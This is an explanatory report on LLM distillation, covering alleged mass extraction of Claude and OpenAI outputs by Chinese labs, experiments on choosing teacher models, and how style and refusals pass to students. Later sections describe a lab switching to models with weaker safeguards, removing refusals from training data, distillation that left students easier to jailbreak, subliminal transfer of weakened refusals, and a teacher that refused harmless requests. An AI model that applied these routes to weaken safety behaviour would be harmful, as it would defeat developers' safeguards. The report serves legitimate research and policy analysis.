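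In the public datasets, the favourite teachers changed from OpenAI's closed models to Chinese open-weight ones. The new teachers were good, free to download and came with permission to train on their outputs. R1 also soon became world-famous. These are prominent datasets and not a representative sample, so they can't show how concentrated developers' choices were overall.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI allege

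Companies that compete with the leading developers reveal much less about their training data. In 2026, the most detailed accounts of which teacher models they used came from the companies whose models they had allegedly copied.

In February, Anthropic said that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Most of the requests involved coding, tool use and multi-step tasks, which Anthropic considers Claude's particular strengths. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and write uncontroversial alternatives to politically sensitive questions. When Claude graded answers, the student model didn't necessarily imitate its text, so Claude wasn't always strictly a teacher.

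Anthropic noticed MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during this time, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

In June, Anthropic said that operators linked to Alibaba had collected 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). By September, Anthropic gave a much larger figure for Alibaba. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes campaigns since February to seven Chinese developers and gives separate counts for five of them.

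| Company | Exchanges in the February account | Exchanges in the September account |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million, in 14 days of July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million, in 17 days of June and July |
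| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000, in 20 days of March and April |

The periods differ too much to rank the companies, and not every exchange becomes a training example. Zhipu, for example, used most of its exchanges to have Claude clean up text Zhipu had already collected. The seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Vicuna's developers had similarly collected ChatGPT conversations, but for free.

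According to Anthropic, Moonshot AI forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, including almost 300,000 in one ten-day period, and returned the answers as though Kimi had written them. DeepSeek allegedly did the same with selected requests. If this is right, someone who asked one of these services for its name and got "Claude" may sometimes have been talking to Claude. Forwarding can't explain the same answer from a downloaded copy of Kimi that someone runs independently.

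On 12 February, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI" and other American companies, in a memo to the US House of Representatives' select committee on China (Taipei Times, 2026). According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from American models for distillation. OpenAI also accused Moonshot AI on 30 September of distillation on a wide scale, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

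OpenAI and Microsoft had already claimed, soon after R1's release, that DeepSeek trained it partly on ChatGPT, according to the Washington think tank FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026). After DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025, some developers suspected that Google's Gemini had also been a teacher. In written testimony to the House committee, Mahmood noted that Google and xAI had also accused Chinese companies of distilling their models. On 8 September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).

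Anthropic and OpenAI are interested parties, since they compete with the companies they accuse and were addressing policymakers as well as the public. In its February post, Anthropic argued that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy it already supported. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* that many people were sceptical of the post. Anthropic had itself paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated books for training. Its figures could still be right, but they rest mainly on account data that outsiders can't examine, though Anthropic says that other companies corroborated some of its attributions.

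DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, didn't immediately respond when Reuters asked about OpenAI's memo. DeepSeek had answered the earlier accusation in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company denied training R1 on reasoning written by OpenAI's models but acknowledged that the web text used to train its base model contained answers from them.

In July 2026, after American officials had accused Moonshot AI of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusations lacked evidence and amounted to a double standard, because many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The ministry didn't name any of these companies. The public datasets built on R1 and Qwen partly support its claim, but R1's licence allowed distillation and Anthropic's terms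 didn't. In September the ministry again rejected the American accusations, saying they had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

### Which explanation fits

Price and access explain many of the publicly documented choices of teacher. Price is consistent with Vicuna's use of free conversations and Orca's use of ChatGPT for most of its data. Dolly 2.0 is hard to explain without considering licence terms, which probably also contributed to the popularity of R1 and Qwen as teachers.

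Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and its terms forbid this kind of training. The companies accused of using Claude anyway could have used one another's open-weight models for no more than the cost of running them. If they went to so much trouble to use Claude, they presumably thought it was better, whether because of test results or its reputation. Price may still have played some part, since Anthropic alleges that stolen payment cards funded some of the accounts.

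Access played a more direct role in Zhipu's case. Zhipu wanted a teacher for cybersecurity and first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model. According to Anthropic, Fable's safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu gave up on it. Its employees then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, specifically because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Both success bias and prestige bias could explain why Zhipu started with Fable, but neither explains the switch well, because Fable's measured ability and reputation hadn't changed.

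MiniMax's quick move can be compared with the urn model of prestige, in which each copier weighs how good a teacher looks against how many copiers it already has. Suppose that 20 developers use an old model, that a new one looks equally good, and that developers put a weight of 0.1 on apparent success. Each model's apparent success is 1, and $a = 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. The chance that the next developer picks the new model is

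$$\frac{a}{2a + 20} \approx \frac{0.11}{20.22} \approx 0.5\%$$

If the new model looks ten times as good, the chance is still only about 5%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why we would expect developers who mainly follow other developers to adopt a new release slowly. MiniMax moved almost half its traffic in a day, before it could have seen many others switch. That fits success bias at least as well as prestige bias, particularly if Anthropic published strong benchmark results with the release.

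However, the calculation treats each release as a separate teacher. A developer may think of the teacher as "Claude", so a new version inherits the old one's following. Or it may trust the company's name, a first-order cue of prestige that works from the first day. One day also leaves little time to train students on both models and compare them, so MiniMax was probably relying on a shortcut. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing whether MiniMax would have moved as quickly to an equally good model from an obscure company.

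Reputation may also have influenced Bespoke Labs' switch from QwQ to R1, but it is a weaker explanation here. DeepSeek was already well known among AI researchers, but R1 had been out for only two days and hadn't yet caused the stock-market panic that made it famous. Bespoke Labs was also replacing a teacher that another group had just used successfully, and a developer who only copied others would have had less reason to switch.

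The number of companies that allegedly chose Claude doesn't establish prestige bias, because Anthropic can see only the developers who use Claude and would have no record of one that considered it and decided against it. EconoTimes also notes that Anthropic's figures don't measure how common distillation is across China's AI industry. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have accused DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distilling their models, so if the accusations are correct, these companies used more than one teacher. The proportions in which they used each teacher are unknown, but would be more informative than the total for any one teacher.

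Most of these records don't show what the developer knew about other teachers, so they can't establish whether it chose a teacher for its success or its prestige. Alpaca's developers reported no test of other teachers, and nobody outside MiniMax knows what it tested. Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos provide better evidence, since they used similar recipes with different teachers and Bespoke Labs reported better results with R1. But Bespoke Labs also changed how it filtered the mathematics answers, which let it keep far more of them, so the improvement may not be due entirely to R1. A cleaner test would give the same student the same questions and change only the teacher.

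## Experiments on whether the leading model is the best teacher

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) compared three teachers while keeping the student and the source of the questions the same. The team had previously used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher because other reasoning datasets did. The student was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (the number before "B" is a model's size in billions of weights), and each teacher supplied 31,600 training examples.

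R1 outscored QwQ-32B on average, and its largest lead was 23 points on one set of science questions, but QwQ was the better teacher. When the training questions were about code, QwQ's student averaged 44.2 on eight benchmarks and R1's averaged 42.3. With maths questions, the averages were 44.2 and 41.6. R1's students did better on some subjects. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus was a much worse teacher than either, and a student trained on its code answers scored 0.5 on the code benchmarks.

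Guha and colleagues gave up R1, the popular teacher, once they had evidence against it, and used QwQ for their final dataset. However, QwQ and the student are both Qwen models, unlike R1, so QwQ may have been the better teacher because its writing was closer to the student's.

### Eleven teachers and five students

A larger experiment by Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, helps to separate these explanations. They had 11 teachers answer the same 5,000 maths problems and trained five base models on each teacher's answers. They repeated this three times and averaged the results. The table gives scores on four maths benchmarks for eight of the teachers and three of the students.

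| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B student | Llama-3.1-8B student | Qwen2.5-3B student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 33.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 33.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 34.2 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 18.2 |
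| Magistral-Small | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 30.6 |

Yang and colleagues used Spearman's correlation to measure how well a teacher's own score predicted its students' scores. The correlation compares two rankings, and is 1 when they match and 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.23, and was 0.49 for the largest student and close to zero for the smallest. The teacher's size was almost no help in predicting students' scores, with an average correlation of 0.01.

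QwQ was again a better teacher than R1 for three of the four Qwen students, by between 3 and 5 points, and about as good for the fourth. R1 was better for the Llama student by one point. This fits the suspicion that family resemblance helped QwQ in Guha and colleagues' test. But family doesn't reliably predict the best teacher either. The Llama student's best teacher was a Qwen model with only 4 billion weights, and the student learned less from Nemotron-Super, which is in the Llama family, than from several Qwen models.

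### Chat and other languages

A good teacher might be easier to identify in maths, which has right answers, than in ordinary conversation. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 teachers of chat, using 100,000 requests and five small base models as students. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Google's Gemma-2-9b beat Gemma-2-27b with almost every student, and the 70B version of Llama 3.1 beat the 405B version.

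GPT-4 was probably the most prestigious teacher in the study, and it came last in a comparison with six open-weight models. Its student averaged 5.7% on two tests of how often judges preferred its answers to those of a fixed competitor, while the student of Qwen2.5-72B averaged 16.2%. Xu and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's answers were shorter than the judges preferred. That may be part of the explanation, but GPT-4's student also came last on the score that corrects for length. The judges were GPT models, but any bias they had toward their own family's style didn't keep GPT-4's student from coming last.

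Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, made a similar comparison for Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. They trained 240 students on text from ten teachers and gave each teacher a score that combines the quality of its text with its students' improvement. Gemma 3 27B scored 0.73 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.14. Neither size nor benchmark performance predicted the score significantly, but the estimates were imprecise, so a moderate effect is still possible. Within a family, the larger model was the better teacher. Gemma's 27B, 12B and 4B versions ranked in that order, and Llama's 70B version scored higher than its 8B one.

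Miranda and colleagues recommend choosing a teacher from the student's own family when there is no better information. They tested 12 teachers with four base models, and on three of the four a teacher from the same family finished first or second. The most striking case was the small OLMo 3 7B, which came second when the student was also OLMo and tenth with each of the other three students. The exception was Llama, whose family's models were poor teachers in these languages to begin with.

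This evidence is a little weaker than it looks, because the teacher's score depends partly on how predictable its text is to the student's base model, which by design favors teachers related to the student. The recommendation did hold up in a separate test in Tagalog. A Gemma student improved when Miranda and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with a higher-scoring teacher, and improved substantially more when they switched to a teacher from the Gemma family.

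### Why good answers can be hard to learn from

Improbable tokens change a student's weights the most, even when they carry only style. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?*, divide the loss into two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{capability}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{style}}$$

The first part covers tokens that help solve the problem, such as code and numbers, and the second covers connecting phrases. The student, Qwen3-8B, tends to begin with something like "Okay, let's see", while the teacher, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, begins "We need to solve". If the student is already a trained reasoning model, learning the teacher's phrases doesn't improve its ability and may disrupt habits its reasoning depends on.

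Training on a stronger model's answers can lower a student's performance. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on GPT-OSS's answers to 80,000 programming questions. Qwen3-8B's score then fell from 55.1 to 41.3 on LiveCodeBench-V5 and from 18.8 to 8.7 on OJBench, both of which are code benchmarks.

They then had the two models write the training answers together, a method they call TESSY. The student first writes up to 20 tokens. A small classifier finds where the connecting phrase ends and deletes the rest. The teacher continues from there, and a second classifier cuts off its text where the problem-solving content ends. The models alternate until the reasoning is complete, and the student writes the final answer. About 78% of the tokens came from the teacher, yet training on this text raised the two scores to 62.9 and 25.4.

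Mixing helped more when the teacher was more different from the student. Compared with training on the teacher's text alone, it raised scores by about 1 point with a large Qwen model as the teacher, 3 points with DeepSeek-R1 and 17 points with GPT-OSS.

Style may not be the whole explanation. GPT-OSS's own answers scored 11 points lower on OJBench than the jointly written ones when limited to 40,000 tokens, but slightly higher when limited to 64,000. The student was also tested with a 40,000-token limit, so if it learned to reason at GPT-OSS's length, it may sometimes have run out of space. Familiar wording alone wasn't enough either. When Qwen3-8B wrote all the training text itself after seeing the teacher's solution, its OJBench score still fell, to 14.2.

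Small students have particular trouble learning from long answers. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* that models with 3B parameters or fewer didn't consistently benefit from long reasoning or from larger teachers. They learned more from a mixture of long and short examples, or of examples from large and small teachers. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they picked the longest of 33 available answers to each problem. Compared with picking at random, this raised the Llama-3.1-8B student's score from 22.1 to 27.3 but slightly lowered the Qwen2.5-3B student's, from 27.9 to 27.1.

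In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each source model only a start-of-text marker, with no question to answer, and let it write whatever came next. They then trained students on about 5 million tokens of the result. Qwen2.5-0.5B gained most from its own text, followed by text from Qwen2.5-7B, then the stronger but differently trained Qwen3-8B, and finally Llama-3.2-1B.

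The researchers also reversed the roles to test whether Qwen models simply write more useful text. A Llama-3.2-1B student gained no more from Qwen2.5-0.5B's text than from its own, and on two benchmarks it did worse. Because the Qwen teacher was smaller than its student, this result is evidence about compatibility but provides little evidence about leading models. The text was also unprompted, which makes it very different from the answers developers usually collect.

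The same study includes a result that the improbability of the text alone doesn't explain. At one sampling temperature, Qwen2.5-0.5B assigned similarly low probabilities to its own text and Llama's, with average losses of 9.10 and 9.01 per token, but only its own text improved its reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suspect that the two kinds of text push the weights in different directions, but they didn't measure this.

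### Predicting which teacher will work

Researchers have looked for cheaper tests than training a student on every candidate's answers. Xu and colleagues proposed the compatibility-adjusted reward:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model (a model trained to rate answers) gives the teacher's answers, $L$ is the student's average loss on them before training, and $\beta$, set to 3, controls how much the loss matters. CAR's ranking of teachers had an average correlation of 0.89 with the students' actual results. But the reward score alone reached 0.87, so in this case most of CAR's predictive power came from the rated quality of the answers.

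In *From Weeks to Hours*, Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask each teacher to rephrase some problems and stop it after 100 tokens, instead of generating full answers. They then choose the teacher whose wording gives the untrained student the lowest average loss. Because the teachers all restate the same problems, differences in loss should mostly reflect their language. When Jin and colleagues trained a student on 1,000 answers from each teacher, the teachers whose rephrasings gave higher losses produced worse students.

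A low loss can also mean that the student has little left to learn. In Yang and colleagues' data, the student's average loss on full answers correlated only 0.49 with the results. Magistral-Small's text was the most familiar to the Qwen2.5-7B student, with a loss of 0.55, and the GPT-OSS models' text was the least familiar. Qwen3-8B, with a loss of 0.65, was a better teacher than Magistral-Small or the GPT-OSS models.

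Their own measure, the rank-surprisal ratio, looks for text that is unexpected but still plausible to the student. For each token they record its surprisal, which is the student's loss on that token, and its rank among all the tokens the student could have produced. They add up both over the whole answer:

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k \min(\text{rank}_k,\, 100)}{\sum_k \text{surprisal}_k}$$

A lower ratio is better. Suppose the student gives a token a probability of 0.01, so its surprisal is 4.6. If that token was the student's third choice, it contributes a ratio of about 0.65. If it was the sixtieth choice, the ratio is about 13, which indicates that the token is unfamiliar to the student. A token that the student expected with a probability of 0.9 has rank 1 but a surprisal of only 0.105, so its ratio is also high, at about 9.5, and the student has little to learn from it.

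This ratio had an average correlation of 0.86 with the students' results. Yang and colleagues then used it to choose among six teachers after seeing only 200 answers from each. Its top two choices gave an average student score of 48.3, compared with 48.7 for the two best teachers and 45.7 for the two largest. The researchers tested the ratio almost entirely on mathematics, and they don't yet have a theory of why it works.

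*In Good GRACEs* (2025) instead examines the gradients that the teacher's text would produce in the student. Its score, GRACE, measures how much those gradients vary and how many directions they cover. GRACE predicted results well on two maths benchmarks, but repetitive padding in a teacher's answers can make its score misleadingly good. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, GRACE's correlation was 0.59.

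Another option is to change the training instead of the teacher. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher scores them. The student never has to imitate text unlike its own. This is easiest with an open-weight teacher, because the scoring often uses the teacher's probabilities.

### How far to trust a leaderboard

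The stronger model was the better teacher in a fair number of these experiments. Qwen2.5-72B taught chat better than Qwen2.5-7B, and the larger Gemma and Llama models were better teachers of other languages. The effect of a teacher also depends on the student. The same GPT-OSS answers that harmed Qwen3-8B slightly improved Qwen3-30B and the base version of Qwen3-8B, which had no trained reasoning habits to lose.

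In Yang and colleagues' experiment, choosing the teacher with the highest benchmark score, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, would have been 3.9 points better than choosing at random, averaged over the five students, and 2.0 points worse than making the best choice for each student. That is a respectable result for a method that requires no testing. But the runner-up, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, scored only 1.1 points lower on the benchmarks, and choosing it would have been 1.1 points worse than choosing at random. Small differences at the top of a leaderboard are therefore a poor reason to prefer one teacher to another.

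Copying the popular choice of 2025, DeepSeek-R1, would have worked well for some developers. R1 was within 0.3 points of the best teacher for the Qwen3-14B and Llama students. For the other three students, it was 4.6 to 6.1 points behind teachers that were much smaller and cheaper to run. A developer with a 3B student would have had good reason to choose a different teacher.

In the urn model of prestige, each teacher looks equally good to everyone, but these results suggest that a teacher's real value depends on the student. Developers who tested teachers carefully would therefore sometimes disagree about which is best. Their answers might still overlap a good deal, because Miranda and colleagues found correlations of 0.57 to 0.87 between the teacher rankings for different base models.

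Most of these students are much smaller than the models that Moonshot AI or DeepSeek sell, and the largest has 30 billion weights. Yang and colleagues' correlations suggest that a teacher's own ability matters more for larger students, though they tested only one student above 8 billion weights. So a company training a very large model on Claude's answers may be right to want the leading teacher. The most similar public tests with closed teachers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini to teach small students.

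## Experiments on inherited style and refusals

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained imitations of ChatGPT to study what a student picks up from its teacher that benchmark scores don't measure. The students were GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 1.5 billion parameters, and LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion. The training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens and included about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT.

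About 70 crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 requests, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated around 70% of the students' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a test of short facts from Wikipedia, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 to 15 after training on the conversations, while ChatGPT scored 31. The students didn't improve on tests of general knowledge or coding either.

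The student models had learned ChatGPT's style. Gudibande and colleagues compared a student's answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same requests. As a baseline, they compared ChatGPT's answers with a second set of its own.

| Measure | LLaMA before training | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT's second answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
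| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Training closed 68 points of the 70-point gap between LLaMA and ChatGPT in their use of lists. When the best student model was asked how one machine-learning algorithm improves on another, it wrote an overview, a list of differences and a summary, like ChatGPT. However, its answer was completely wrong, while ChatGPT's was mostly correct.

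Repetition is probably part of the reason. A habit such as ending with a summary recurs in thousands of training examples, while a given fact may appear in only one. The students did learn to answer factual questions when the data focused on them. After training on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of Natural Questions, the larger LLaMA scored 27. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a modest amount of this training mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. They also warned that training a student to copy answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess.

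The crowd workers had apparently responded to a confident manner, which is something like a first-order cue of prestige. A developer who relied on such ratings would have overestimated what a student model gained from ChatGPT, and might therefore have kept using ChatGPT as a teacher.

The student models wrote less toxic text as they trained on more of ChatGPT's answers, because they learned to decline requests in a similar way. OpenAI had carefully trained ChatGPT to do this, and the students got some of the benefit without safety training of their own.

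### What reasoning data changed

Students now learn more than style from their teachers, at least in subjects with checkable answers. DeepSeek trained six official students of R1 on about 800,000 examples, many of which contained R1's written reasoning. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) reports that these students rival GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini in maths and code. Unlike a bare answer, written reasoning shows the student a method it can apply to new problems. The base models were also much better than LLaMA, and Gudibande and colleagues had already found that a better base model helped more than additional ChatGPT text.

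How the reasoning is written still matters. *TraceForge* (2026) kept the questions and final answers fixed but replaced the teacher's reasoning with reasoning in a form more familiar to the student. Results improved by 3.7 and 7.1 points in two comparisons. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that a teacher's unfamiliar phrasing can make it harder for the student to learn what the teacher knows.

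Students can also learn to imitate the style of reasoning better than they learn to use it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. Whether this model refused a request depended largely on the first sentence of its reasoning, while in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B the decision developed more gradually. The study suggests that distillation may be one cause, because the student learned to imitate reasoning instead of discovering through reinforcement learning which reasoning worked. The two models differ in many other ways, so this is only a possible explanation.

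A student that uses software tools can also inherit working habits. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a student trained on records of it fixing software bugs. The student used the teacher's full range of actions but varied them less. Its successful attempts overlapped slightly more with the teacher's (0.204) than its failed attempts did (0.193), but the difference is too small to show that imitation caused the success.

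### Refusals are training examples

In 2023 many open models refused requests in nearly the same words as ChatGPT, although their developers hadn't written any refusals. Hartford's *Uncensored Models* explains that some of the ChatGPT answers in the training data were refusals, and the models learned from these when to refuse and how to word it.

In one training example for WizardLM, a student of ChatGPT, the task was to imagine being a spy and hide a message in a list of quotes about success. The answer began "As an AI assistant, I cannot assist in any illegal or unethical activities". Training doesn't separate mistaken refusals from justified ones, so a student can inherit both. Some of ChatGPT's refusals also mentioned OpenAI, so a single example could teach a student both the refusal and the name of ChatGPT's maker.

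Some developers disliked these refusals and removed many of them from the data before training. Hartford did this with WizardLM's data and otherwise followed the original training procedure as closely as possible. The resulting model was much more compliant. Since the training examples were the main change, this is fairly direct evidence that the refusals had come from those examples. It is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment would provide, because Hartford reported no refusal rates and had also removed answers that seemed biased.

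A user in winglian's *sharegpt dataset* asked for such a version, a Vicuna model trained on conversations with fewer "as an AI model" responses. In the discussion *Which dataset?*, a user was surprised that a model supposedly trained on filtered data still began answers with "As a language model, I must remind you...". The filter may have missed some examples, the student may have learned the phrase from other cautious answers, or the user may have been wrong about the training data.

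### Recognizing a teacher from its student

If students inherit style, it should be possible to identify a student's teacher from its writing, provided that teachers write differently from one another. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier on 10,000 answers each from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek. It identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

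Much of the information was in the choice of words. Classifiers were still 88.9% accurate after the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer. When only formatting such as headings, bold text and lists was left, accuracy was 73.1%. The classifiers didn't depend only on phrasing, since they could identify 91.4% of answers after another model had paraphrased them. When the other model summarized the answers instead, accuracy fell to 58.1%.

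Sun and colleagues then tested whether students inherit these differences. They trained Llama and Gemma base models on the same ChatGPT conversations, and a classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where guessing would give 50%. They also trained one copy of a Qwen base model on Llama's answers and another on Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart 98.9% of the time.

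Naming the teacher is harder. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on text from five teachers and tried to match each student with its teacher. Measuring the overall similarity between student and teacher texts was almost useless. A classifier using grammatical patterns four words long, such as determiner, adjective, noun, preposition ("a charming story about"), worked better. It was right 51% to 71% of the time on seven datasets, again compared with 20% for guessing. A classifier that used the words themselves scored 44% to 68% and was better on only one dataset. These figures come from the paper's results table; its text gives somewhat lower ones for three datasets.

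Grammar may have worked better because it depends less on the subject. Two summaries of the same film review share many words no matter who wrote them.

Resemblance between released models is harder to interpret. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a judge model to rate how closely various models' answers resembled GPT-4o's in style, logic and content, on a scale from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.10 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 3.63, while an earlier version of GPT-4o scored 4.24. The measure does respond to training, since a small Qwen model trained on the evaluation data went from 3.55 on one set of questions after one pass to 4.22 after three. But two models can also give similar answers because they learned from the same web pages, or because most good answers to a question are alike.

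A resemblance between two models doesn't show which one learned from the other. When Sun and colleagues removed ChatGPT from their classifier's options and added Phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on a large amount of model-written text, the classifier attributed 55.9% of ChatGPT's answers to Phi-4. A distinctive style may not come from a teacher. *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) examines how recognizable patterns can arise from the way a model is trained, including its size and training settings.

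### Comparing a student with its earlier self

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, deal with some of these problems by comparing the student with an earlier model from the same line, such as its base model. For each candidate teacher $k$, they calculate

$$f_k = \ell_R(y^{(k)}) - \ell_S(y^{(k)})$$

where $y^{(k)}$ is the teacher's text, $\ell_S$ is the student's average loss per token on it, and $\ell_R$ is the earlier model's. The teacher with the highest score is the one whose text has become most predictable to the student since the earlier model.

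Suppose the student's loss is 0.9 on teacher A's text and 0.7 on teacher B's. Looking only at the student, B seems the better match. But if the earlier model's losses were 1.4 and 0.8, then A's score is 0.5 and B's is only 0.1. B's text was easy to predict all along, and A is the more likely teacher. (The numbers are invented.)

Rawat and colleagues trained 24 students on answers from three teachers and kept the 19 that improved. With four candidate teachers, their method identified the right one for all 19 students. The student's loss alone identified the right teacher for 29% of one teacher's students and for none of the other teachers' students. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher.

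The method also picked R1 out of ten candidate teachers for seven released models known to be its students. But accuracy fell to zero when the researchers used only R1's final answers, without its reasoning. This seriously limits the method's use for tracing closed teachers that don't show their full reasoning.

Choosing among candidates is also much easier than establishing that any of them was the teacher. The method requires a threshold for how far ahead the leading candidate must be. When Rawat and colleagues set this threshold without using examples from the teacher in question, accuracy was 60.5%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. They assumed a single teacher, but the companies accused of distillation may have used several.

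One of their tentative results complicates the comparison between R1 and QwQ. Compared with its preview version, QwQ-32B had moved closer to R1 than to any other candidate, and Alibaba released it two months after R1. If QwQ learned from R1, Guha and colleagues may still have been passing on some of R1's traits when they replaced R1 with QwQ as a teacher.

Rawat and colleagues also found an easily measured trait that nobody would choose a teacher for. OpenAI's o1 and o3 models use unusual Unicode characters more often than other models. The researchers trained four students on o1's answers and found traces of this pattern in all four, more strongly than in any of the comparison models.

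### When students don't inherit refusals

A student can copy only the refusals that are in its training data, so the refusals it learns depend on which requests the developer sends to the teacher. CTGT, an American AI company, trained OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on finance answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The teacher refused politically sensitive questions about China or answered them in ways favourable to the Chinese government. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a test on 152 pairs of questions, each made up of a question about China and a similar one about something else. The student didn't inherit the teacher's political behaviour. CTGT's founder, cgorlla, writes in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it* that the student answered like the American model it was built from.

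This result is less surprising given that the training data contained no sensitive material about China. It shows that one student trained on one teacher's finance answers didn't pick up the teacher's political behaviour. A developer who trained on the teacher's answers to political questions would presumably get a different result.

R1's official students may be a similar case. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 questions that R1 censored but three other models didn't flag as harmful. R1 gave a stock answer favourable to China in 97.3% of cases and refused outright in the rest. Its students censored very few of the questions. R1 skipped its usual reasoning when it gave these censored answers, so if DeepSeek selected training examples mainly for their reasoning, it would have excluded most of them, perhaps without intending to.

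Students may not learn the right behavior from refusals in their training data. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three students on a teacher's safe responses to make them more resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. All three became easier to jailbreak. When the training data contained only simple refusals, the jailbreak success rate fell by 1.7 and 6.7 percentage points for two of the students but rose by 7.0 points for the third.

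Rare refusals are especially hard to pass on through text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), the teachers almost always refused when a particular trigger was present. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behaviour, but students trained to match the teachers' probabilities could inherit considerably more. A student also doesn't necessarily inherit all of an overcautious teacher's refusals. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests, but a student trained with a form of on-policy distillation didn't learn to do so.

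A dataset that lacks refusals can be harmful. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) found that a teacher with weakened refusals can partly pass this weakness on to its student through harmless answers.

### When later training removes refusals

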